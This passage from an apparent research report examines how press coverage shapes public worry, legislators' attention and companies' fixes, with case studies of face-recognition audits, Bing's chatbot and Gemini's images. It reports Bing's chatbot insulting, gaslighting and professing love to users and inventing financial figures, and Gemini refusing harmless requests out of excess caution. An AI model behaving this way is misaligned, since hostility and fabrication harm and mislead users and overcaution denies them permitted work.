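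The pattern fits the theory of social amplification, which Yao and Xi used to design the study. But it would look much the same if anxious people were quicker to notice hallucinations and to remember alarming news, in which case their worry would explain their view of the media. The survey also measured what people thought of the coverage, which may differ from the coverage they saw. Yao and Xi's statistical model estimates how strongly each belief is associated with the next, but it assumes which one influences the other.

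### Jobs and children against extinction

The ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments let people mark every danger a little higher, whereas Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked people to choose between messages about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, which allowed the researchers to score the messages against one another.

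Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and all three messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and extinction, and extinction came last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

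Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly chosen one can pull down the average. The mental health theme's score rose to about zero when a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality was left out. The wording of the extinction messages may also have lowered their scores. Respondents only said which messages they found compelling, and nobody observed whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to press for rules on AI. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the result ran against their own experience.

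In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. When they talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose families blame chatbots for their suicides. News reports had evidently given them these examples.

The message test and the headline experiments are compatible, because a story about extinction can make readers slightly more worried about it and still be among the least likely to get them to act.

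### Human-like and "rogue" wording

Stories about AI incidents often describe the system as if it were a person. The Financial Times, for example, reported that the agent in the Kiro outage had decided to delete a working environment. Critics think such language gives readers a false idea of what the systems are.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answered again. Four of the packets described either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, in human-like or neutral terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version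 referred to "the mechanisms behind them". With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The 12 included who is responsible for harm and whether humans could lose control of AI.

A fifth packet contained published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading it, its 97 readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but their views on the responsibility of users and developers barely changed. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for this packet. They asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about safety testing, in the same order for everyone, so the change in questions may explain part of the drop in faith in testing. They add that human-like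 wording could still matter over long exposure or through small effects on very large audiences.

Wording may have more effect on how much people trust a particular system. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. They trusted AI more when the article stressed progress than when it stressed risk, and machine-like descriptions, which emphasised precision, increased trust further. The effects were modest. No one read a neutral version, so it is unclear whether stressing progress raised trust or stressing risk lowered it.

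What a story says the machine did seems to matter more than whether the language is human-like. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a fictional story in which an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. About 50 people read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame:

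| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI seeks power and chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI more and the user less when the AI chose the method. They blamed an AI that pursued power for itself, the version closest to a "rogue AI" headline, no more than one that picked a criminal way to carry out an innocent request. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer highly responsible for causing the harm and gave the user a smaller share of responsibility, but the AI's share did not fall. Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed partly about how much the agent had chosen for itself, and this evidence suggests that the answer affects whom readers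 blame.

A company might benefit if the public blamed its AI rather than the company. In a study described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, the researcher sometimes gave the AI in a story a name, age, height and hobby. People who attributed a more human-like mind to the AI blamed it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave the company less. Other research suggests that people do hold developers responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which reviews this research before reporting its own experiment, says that people expected developers to pay more of the damage than users. In a British YouGov poll in August 2026, 56 per cent held the company that built the AI most responsible for incidents like those then in the news.

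### Legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether a dramatic story counts for less than good information with legislators, who have staff and can call on experts. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. The emails told a story, offered expert information with fact sheets, or, as a control, gave only background on the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. One of the stories was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

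The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI that December. Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Legislators responded as much to ethics as to economics, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in states whose legislatures had more staff and resources, and in states with little experience of AI policy.

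The percentages are relative to the control group, so they do not show how many legislators engaged, and the emails came from a think tank, not a newspaper. Two other findings suggest that the result is not limited to AI or email. Penn State researchers ran five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use, with the result reported in Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. *Bottom Up?*, which analysed more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators take up national debates but also respond to local concerns and regional media. But the AI experiment predates ChatGPT. Since the emails had the most effect where legislators knew least about AI policy, a single story probably has less effect now that many more states have dealt with the subject.

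### Worry, priorities and demands

News coverage can make people more worried, change which risks worry them most, or change what they want done, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. In the experiments, alarming text raised worry modestly, and the effect lasted at least a few minutes.

There is much less evidence for agenda-setting theory's prediction that coverage changes which problems people worry about most. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did not make people worry more about catastrophe than about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025, more than two years into the boom in AI news, people surveyed in five countries (about 2,000 in each) still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction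 statement and a global summit on AI safety, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can search for a topic without ranking it above others, but the rise suggests that reports of particular deaths interested them in regulation when general warnings had not.

Researchers know least about what people want done about AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI and about policies to govern it, but their main article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues in which people who read about AI as technological progress supported related policies more, and people who read about its risks supported them less. A follow-up found that people who understood AI poorly were more sensitive to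 negative coverage and less supportive of adopting it. But a reader who wants less AI could just delete an app, without asking for better testing or a new law.

Legislators can also pay attention to an issue without changing how they vote. *Limits of Lobbying* reviews two earlier experiments in which expert information alone did not reliably change what legislators did. In one of them, lobbyists who spoke to a legislator's staff changed the legislator's position only if they took the staff member out to dinner.

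## What social media and face-recognition companies did after bad press

Companies can respond to criticism long before legislators do. Researchers have measured some of these responses by counting how often social media platforms rewrote their rules and by testing the same companies' face-analysis software before and after a critical report.

### Policy changes at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

Marchal, Hoes and colleagues (2025), in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, analysed 19,560 articles that 26 American and British news outlets published between 2005 and the start of 2021. Each article named Facebook, Twitter or YouTube in the headline and dealt with the company's own conduct. A language-analysis program, which was right about 80 per cent of the time, classified 34 per cent of the articles as negative. Most of the negative articles were about Facebook.

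Marchal and colleagues compared this coverage with 252 changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. They used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study, for example, how long patients stay well before an illness returns. Here the model estimates how likely a platform is to change a policy at each point after its last change, given that it has not yet done so. The researchers added up the negative coverage since the last change and reset the total to zero after each change, because they assumed that a change relieves the pressure on the company. They allowed companies a week to react.

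Each additional unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6 per cent higher chance of a policy change. These increases compound, so ten more units correspond to a chance about 1.79 times as high (1.06^10). For a platform with a 5 in 100 chance of changing a policy in a given week, that would be about 9 in 100.

That example only illustrates the arithmetic. The 5 in 100 is invented, and a unit is a step in a running total built for the model, so ten units are not the same as ten articles. The calculation also holds everything else constant, although more negative articles mean more coverage overall, which had a slight association in the opposite direction. It also assumes the effect is steady, but the researchers' own checks showed that it was not.

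The association was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous policy change. It had disappeared by about 32 weeks and then turned negative, though the negative result is less certain. Time was measured from the last policy change, not from the scandal, so this does not mean that a scandal loses its effect after three months. One possible explanation is that companies that change nothing during eight months of criticism are the kind that will keep resisting it.

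Negative coverage was associated with a higher chance of a policy change, but each additional unit of accumulated articles mentioning regulatory action went with a 13 per cent lower chance. A company under investigation may prefer to wait until it knows what the regulator will demand, or its lawyers may worry that a new rule will look like an admission. The study did not test either explanation, and it measured regulation only through the news. A recent policy change by a rival also went with a 32 per cent lower chance of a change, which is surprising if platforms copy one another.

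Marchal and colleagues also checked whether policy changes affected later coverage, and found no significant effect over the following one to four weeks. This suggests that a platform that changes its rules cannot count on better coverage in the next month. But they ran this check to make sure that policy changes were not themselves causing bad press, and it groups major reforms with minor edits, so the average could easily hide favorable coverage of a few good reforms.

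The study's main limitation is that it counts changes without assessing whether they were improvements. A stricter rule against harassment counts as one change, and so does a privacy policy that lets the company collect more data. A rule that a company adopts under pressure and later withdraws counts as two. In October 2020 Facebook promised to stop running political ads once the polls closed in the American election, and it lifted the ban in March 2021. Barrett and Kreiss (2019), in *Platform transience*, found that pressure from journalists was one cause of Facebook's rapid changes to its election policies, and argued that constant change makes a platform harder to hold to account.

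### Shocks and exceptions

A company can also answer criticism with a concession that doesn't change its normal practice. Ananny and Gillespie, in *Public Platforms*, call this a cycle of shocks and exceptions. A public shock is an incident that draws enough criticism to become widely visible, raises questions about how a platform basically works, and pressures its owners to behave differently. If critics push hard enough, the company makes an exception, which is a departure from its usual practice in particular circumstances.

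Their main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, whose software raises fares when demand is high. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in October 2012, many fares reportedly more than doubled, and customers and reporters accused Uber of profiteering. Uber first defended the higher prices as a way to get more drivers onto the road, then dropped them on 1 November and gave up its share of the fares for a day, at a reported cost of $100,000.

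New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to keep its fares during emergencies below those of the three most expensive days in the previous two months. Uber extended the policy to the whole United States but not to other countries. That December a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and people leaving the area found fares at up to four times the usual level. After more criticism, Uber removed the increase, offered refunds and apologised.

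Uber's cap did limit what customers paid, but Ananny and Gillespie suspect that the company chose a level that would rarely come into play. They also point out that the debate about emergencies took higher prices at all other times for granted. They see weaknesses in relying on public outcry to govern companies. It usually concerns one company and one incident, it fades quickly, and it may relieve pressure for change, which makes lasting rules harder to win. A company can also quietly undo an exception later.

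Ananny and Gillespie argue that a company whose software learns can also defend itself by teaching users to see the service as permanently unfinished, and each failure as helping to improve the next version. When Google's image-recognition tool labelled black people as gorillas, Google apologised and reported a week later that the problem was fixed. According to Ananny and Gillespie, it credited the general improvement of its algorithm, not a repair of the specific fault.

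### Naming companies in an audit

The clearest measurements of whether a company fixed its product come from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited three commercial systems using portraits of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The systems made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but were wrong about darker-skinned women up to a third of the time.

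Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, on 19 December 2017. The paper named no company at that point, but the published version named all three. The New York Times reported the study on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is a system's error rate on the group it handled worst minus its error rate on the group it handled best, in percentage points.

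| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 (%) | Overall error, August 2018 (%) | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |

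All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji think it helped to name several competitors at once, since none would want to be the only one that had done nothing. This is strong evidence of a substantive fix, because outsiders measured the failure before the companies changed their products and measured it again afterward, using photographs the companies had not been given.

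It is weaker evidence that publicity was the cause. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, but from a worse start. Both did better overall in 2018 than IBM and Face++ had in 2017. The companies also knew of the problem well before the public did. IBM took 66 days to release its new version and had results ready for the researchers' conference talk on 24 February 2018, so it must have started work after the private notice and before the newspaper story. Like Meta when it deleted its chatbot rules, IBM was reacting at least partly to publicity it knew was coming.

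In the second test, Buolamwini and Raji also found that IBM's software had an error rate of 16.97 per cent for darker-skinned women, while IBM had reported 3.46 per cent on its own copy of the audit. IBM's announcement made the problem look almost solved, but the company had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

### What later audits found

Amazon, which had lagged in 2018, improved after Buolamwini and Raji named it. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on photographs of celebrities. Amazon and Microsoft had both released new versions in response to the earlier audits. Clarifai, whose gender software nobody had publicly audited, had notably larger gaps between groups when identifying gender. This repeats the earlier pattern, with Amazon now among the named companies, and makes it more likely that the audits caused the improvements.

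The repairs did not work equally well on other faces. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, tested three commercial systems on 6,579 photographs of cricketers from eight countries. The table gives the gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

| Company | Celebrities | Cricketers from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa | Cricketers from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies |
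|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.1 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Amazon | 0.8 | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 0.9 | 9.7 | 38.5 |

The bias had almost gone on the celebrity photographs but remained on those of cricketers, although only 369 of the pictures in the last column are of women, and sports photographs may be harder for reasons other than skin tone. On portraits of Indian volunteers, Microsoft's software had no gap, while Megvii's Face++ had a 19-point gap. Microsoft seems to have fixed the bias more broadly than Megvii did, which the celebrity test alone could not reveal.

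The audits also tested only how well software guessed gender, so improvement on that task did not show that police would stop arresting the wrong people. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology think tank in Washington, argued that newspaper headlines about Amazon were misleading because they confused software that guesses gender with software that identifies people. The distinction is correct, but software that identifies people was also biased. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

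In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law on it. This was more than two years after *Gender Shades*, and the news was then mainly about policing. The audits had given critics evidence, but the protests, a much larger event, persuaded the companies to give up customers.

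### A fix that the police reversed in private

British police officials reduced bias in their face-recognition software and then reversed the change, without the public knowing. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that a government-commissioned review told police chiefs in September 2024 that software for searching custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the confidence level the software needed to suggest a match, which greatly reduced the bias.

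The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. The government published test results in December 2025. At a lower setting, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, the false-match rates were 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, with 9.9 per cent for black women. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, which regulates data protection, said it was disappointed that the Home Office and the police had not told it about the problem despite regular contact.

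Nobody can know whether publicity in 2024 would have kept the higher setting in place. But the forces were losing leads every day because of the correction, while the people who benefited from it did not know it existed and could not object when it ended. When reporters revealed the reversal more than a year later, the Home Office and the council refused to say which setting the police were using. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias, which would be tested early in 2026.

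### Whether the press can recognise a real repair

A related question in management research is whether companies get better coverage for dealing with a problem or for distracting people from it. *Managing the Message* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes technical actions, which could address the causes of wrongdoing, from ceremonial ones, which may improve a company's image and draw attention away from those causes. For a toymaker, improving its test for lead in paint would be a technical action, and donating to a children's hospital would be a ceremonial one.

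One study tracked 45 American toy companies from 1998 to 2007, when almost half of them recalled a total of 56 million toys. For each quarter, it compared the size of each company's recalls, the tone of its news coverage, and the actions it had announced, using more than 5,500 press releases. Larger recalls brought less favourable coverage. Announcing technical actions softened that effect, and announcing ceremonial ones made it worse. When competitors had recalled their toys, however, ceremonial actions helped companies that the press might otherwise have found guilty by association.

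This result is encouraging because it suggests that reporters covering a company's own failure reward the more useful response. But Zavyalova and colleagues counted an action as technical if it could address the cause, without requiring evidence that it made toys safer. They also measured announcements, so their data would miss a company that improved its factory without announcing it.

*Watchdog or lapdog?*, by the management scholar Michael Bednar, found that the press responded favourably to companies that made their boards look more independent, even when the changes were largely symbolic and still protected managers' interests. Bednar also examined how this coverage affected chief executives' job security and pay.

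The difference may come from what reporters can check. Lead in a toy is an obvious problem, and a new test for lead clearly addresses it. It is much harder to see from outside whether a director with no formal ties to a company is a friend of its chief executive. If this explanation is right, companies should most easily get credit for symbolic changes when the cause of a failure is obscure.

Press attention can also affect companies that reporters never mention. Research on large Canadian companies between 2004 and 2009, described in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, found that coverage encouraged better governance practices in the companies covered and in others connected to them. Marchal and colleagues found no such copying among social media platforms, and Amazon's and Kairos's face-recognition systems had large accuracy gaps in 2018, months after their competitors had been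 in the news. Companies may be quicker to copy another company's new committee than to rebuild a product, because a committee costs less.

### How AI developers differ

These studies apply only partly to companies that make chatbots and AI agents. Social media platforms control what their users do largely through written rules, which researchers can find in archives and count. An AI developer can change a chatbot by retraining it, adding a filter or editing the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, and most of these changes leave no public document. Some developers describe their tests in a system card, a report published with a model, but they choose what goes into it.

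Chatbots are also harder to retest than face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Raji could run the same photographs through the same services a year later and count the errors. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and some failures appear only after a long conversation. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) applies the approach of *Gender Shades* to image generators from Google and OpenAI. When a prompt does not specify a person's gender or skin tone, no single picture is the right answer, so an auditor can find bias only by looking at many pictures together.

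A fix also has to keep working when a developer replaces the model, which may happen several times a year. Even for older face-analysis services, follow-up audits found different results at different times, and disparities remained after the first audit (*Two-Face*, 2021).

AI developers may also have more reason than social media platforms to fear a lawsuit after a damaging news story. Ananny and Gillespie describe how American law has long protected platforms from liability for what their users post. That protection fits chatbots less well, because their words come from the company's own product.

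AI developers are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can type the question that caused a scandal into a chatbot, while no reporter could search the British police database. Companies therefore have a strong reason to fix the chatbot's answer to that question quickly, but much less reason to look for the same fault in conversations that nobody has published.

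## Bing's chatbot in 2023 and Gemini's images in 2024

Microsoft and Google each had a publicized failure soon after releasing their own generative AI products. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent hostile messages and declarations of love to people testing it. A year later, Google's Gemini generated images of Black Nazi soldiers. Both incidents caused more embarrassment than injury, and both companies changed the product within days.

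### Tay and the first complaints about Sydney

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages, 16 hours after releasing it on 23 March 2016, according to a timeline by the AI critic Gary Marcus. Tay was an experiment that nobody depended on. The new Bing, which Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023, was a search engine with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI (Mollman, 2023), so it had strong reasons to keep the product running.

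Complaints about the chatbot began before its public release. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's community forum that a new chat mode in Bing called "Sidney" was misbehaving. One of the chatbot's replies in that thread was "I do not need or want your feedback." The programmer Simon Willison (2023) publicised the complaint on 20 February 2023. Four days later, Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* reported that the chatbot had unsettled users months before its public launch.

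More odd conversations appeared online within days of Microsoft letting testers in. On 12 February a user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot answered that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022, then gave the current date as 12 February 2023. Willison collected this exchange and others under a heading about Bing "gaslighting people". In the same article he described a less striking fault, in which Bing invented financial figures when users asked it to compare companies. He called this "pretty much a worst-case scenario" for a search engine.

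Bing's chatbot compared O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel, but still found its hostility unsettling. The best-known account was a New York Times column of 16 February, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). It described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and told Roose it loved him. A week earlier, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

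Most of these stories portrayed the chatbot as a personality with a name, moods and, in a Fortune headline, a "dark side". That framing suggests that the problem was something hidden inside the chatbot that Microsoft should keep from coming out. The invented financial figures could have misled many more people, but they made a less interesting story.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had already explained the behaviour in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which was online by the morning of 16 February, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) shows. Microsoft said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". The company thought this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the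 model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that such replies took a lot of prompting and that most people would not see them.

The next day, 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the cap to the incidents with researchers and journalists. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft attributed it to user feedback and to the confusion that long conversations caused. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new conversation, which cleared the earlier messages so they could not influence the next reply. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

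Many users disliked the cap. A few days later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 a day and said that it intended "to bring back longer chats", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The daily limit rose to 100 about a week after the cap was introduced, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. On 8 March Microsoft raised the limits to 10 turns per conversation and 120 a day, and it later raised them to 15 and 150, then to 20 and 200. It also added a setting that let users choose "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" answers.

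### Cause or conditions

The five-turn cap prevented the long conversations, such as one lasting two hours, in which reporters had seen the worst behaviour. Microsoft said conversation length was one cause of that behaviour. If so, the cap should have reduced bizarre replies for all users, not only journalists.

But the cap did not stop the model from copying a user's tone, and it could not prevent failures early in a conversation. In the *Avatar* exchange, the chatbot made its mistake in the second reply and contradicted itself in the third. The cap also did not help with invented financial figures, which Microsoft planned to address by giving the model four times as much source material for its answers. Few outsiders would notice that change, but it may have mattered more than the cap to people who used Bing for search.

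Microsoft had also set the limit at a third of the length at which it said trouble began, which looks like either a wide safety margin or a quick choice made under pressure. The later limits of 15 and 20 turns again allowed conversations of the length that Microsoft had blamed. Either its engineers had improved the model by then, or the company had decided to accept the remaining risk. A Microsoft executive, quoted by Digital Trends, said in March that "steady progress with quality of experience" had given the company the confidence to expand. Microsoft's posts on the first week and on the cap didn't say how often the chatbot turned hostile, so outsiders had no baseline for measuring that progress. Testers and reporters could try the chatbot again, but the published checks were Microsoft's own.

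Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not normally turn up such long conversations. That defence is weaker because a user had described much the same behaviour on Microsoft's own forum in November 2022, 11 weeks before the launch. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone responsible for the chatbot read the complaint. If they did, it changed little, whereas Microsoft capped chat sessions within ten days once journalists were describing the same behaviour.

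OpenAI dealt with a different complaint in the same week. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would let users customise ChatGPT to curb its biases, and that it admitted the chatbot sometimes refused requests it should have answered. Google had both problems with Gemini a year later.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google let its Gemini chatbot create images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that a request for Nazi-era German soldiers produced a racially mixed group, and a request for the US Founding Fathers produced people who were not white. Gizmodo (2024) reported that other users complained about Black Vikings and said Gemini refused to draw white people.

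Gizmodo reported in its headline that people had accused Gemini of being "racist against white people". Critics on the American right used the term "woke AI" for a system built to promote left-wing views on race and gender. In this framing, Google's politics caused the problem, and the solution was to remove them from Gemini.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February (Android Central, *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*). The next day Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had adjusted the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may not want, for example, every football player in a picture to have the same ethnicity. He said that the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly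 not show a range" and that, separately, the model had become much more cautious over time and had begun to refuse harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

So the failure came from precautions. Earlier image generators often showed only one kind of person, and Google applied its correction for this where it did not belong. The caution that caused the refusals was probably also a safeguard taken too far. Raghavan listed violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people among the problems Google had set out to avoid.

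This account is compatible with part of the political criticism. Showing a varied group when a user has not specified one is a choice about what a good picture looks like, and critics may reasonably object to it. Their claims about intent are less convincing, because pictures of Black Nazi soldiers serve no political programme and look more like the result of a rule applied without regard to context. Raghavan gave no technical detail about the adjustment and did not explain why testing had missed the problem, so outsiders had to take much of his explanation on trust.

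The two explanations also suggest different fixes. Someone who blames politics would remove the adjustment, and a request for football players might then go back to producing only men of one race. Someone who blames a rule that was applied too broadly would keep the rule for general requests and turn it off for specific or historical ones. The second fix is harder, but it addresses both complaints.

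### How the feature came back

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the results were "completely unacceptable". NPR (2024) reported that he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. These promises went well beyond image generation, and they concerned internal procedures that outsiders could not inspect. Raghavan's post is one of the few official, voluntary replies that Richards and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database.

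Gemini did not generate images of people for about six months. On 28 August 2024 Google announced that the feature would return with a newer image model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers using Gemini in English. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of children, or very violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its tests and done more red-teaming.

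Google therefore kept the feature off for much longer than Microsoft restricted long conversations. The loss probably mattered less, since Gemini could still answer questions and draw other things, while Bing's chatbot was the main attraction of the new search engine. Google also had six months to rebuild the feature instead of loosening a limit week by week, as Microsoft did.

Rerunning the requests that caused the scandal would show whether Gemini now drew Vikings accurately, but it would show much less about how Gemini handled open-ended requests. The scandal produced many examples but no count of failures, so nobody could repeat it as a test the way Buolamwini and Raji repeated theirs.

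### From pictures to government contracts

On 23 July 2025, seventeen months after the pause, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traces the example to Gemini and Meta's image tool, Imagine, in 2024.

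The order attributes the images to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Google had described a setting that worked as intended for some requests and went wrong on others, but the order presents the problem as a conflict between ideology and truth. The Gemini coverage probably did not cause the order by itself, since the administration was opposing DEI programmes throughout the government, but it provided a vivid example that most readers could understand without technical knowledge.

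Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers factual answers, historical accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the system.

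The order's binding rule applies only to language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Google had built Gemini's image feature on an image model, Imagen 2. The rule would cover the text of a chatbot that also makes pictures, but not a tool that only makes pictures, even though pictures provoked the complaint.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 120 days to turn the order into guidance and took three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, told agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. For every language model they buy, agencies must ask the supplier for at least:

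- a policy on acceptable use
- a system card or similar summary of the model, its training or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics. For image and voice tools, agencies should follow the guidance only "where practicable".

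The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* said the guidance instructed suppliers to measure and disclose political bias. This overstates the requirements, because the bias tests are optional and most of the compulsory items are documents that large developers already publish. By then, the political framing had affected how journalists read the guidance.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (March 2026), Hickok criticised the guidance for letting suppliers assess themselves. An earlier OMB memo on buying AI had required independent evaluation, which the new guidance did not mention. Complaints about a model's answers could go to the supplier instead of the government. Most major developers already had contracts, which agencies had to change only "to the extent practicable". Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for AI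 regulation, also said that agencies were still using xAI's Grok after a coalition of groups had told OMB that Grok broke the order. If that is right, the administration enforced neutrality selectively.

### Where the rules stand

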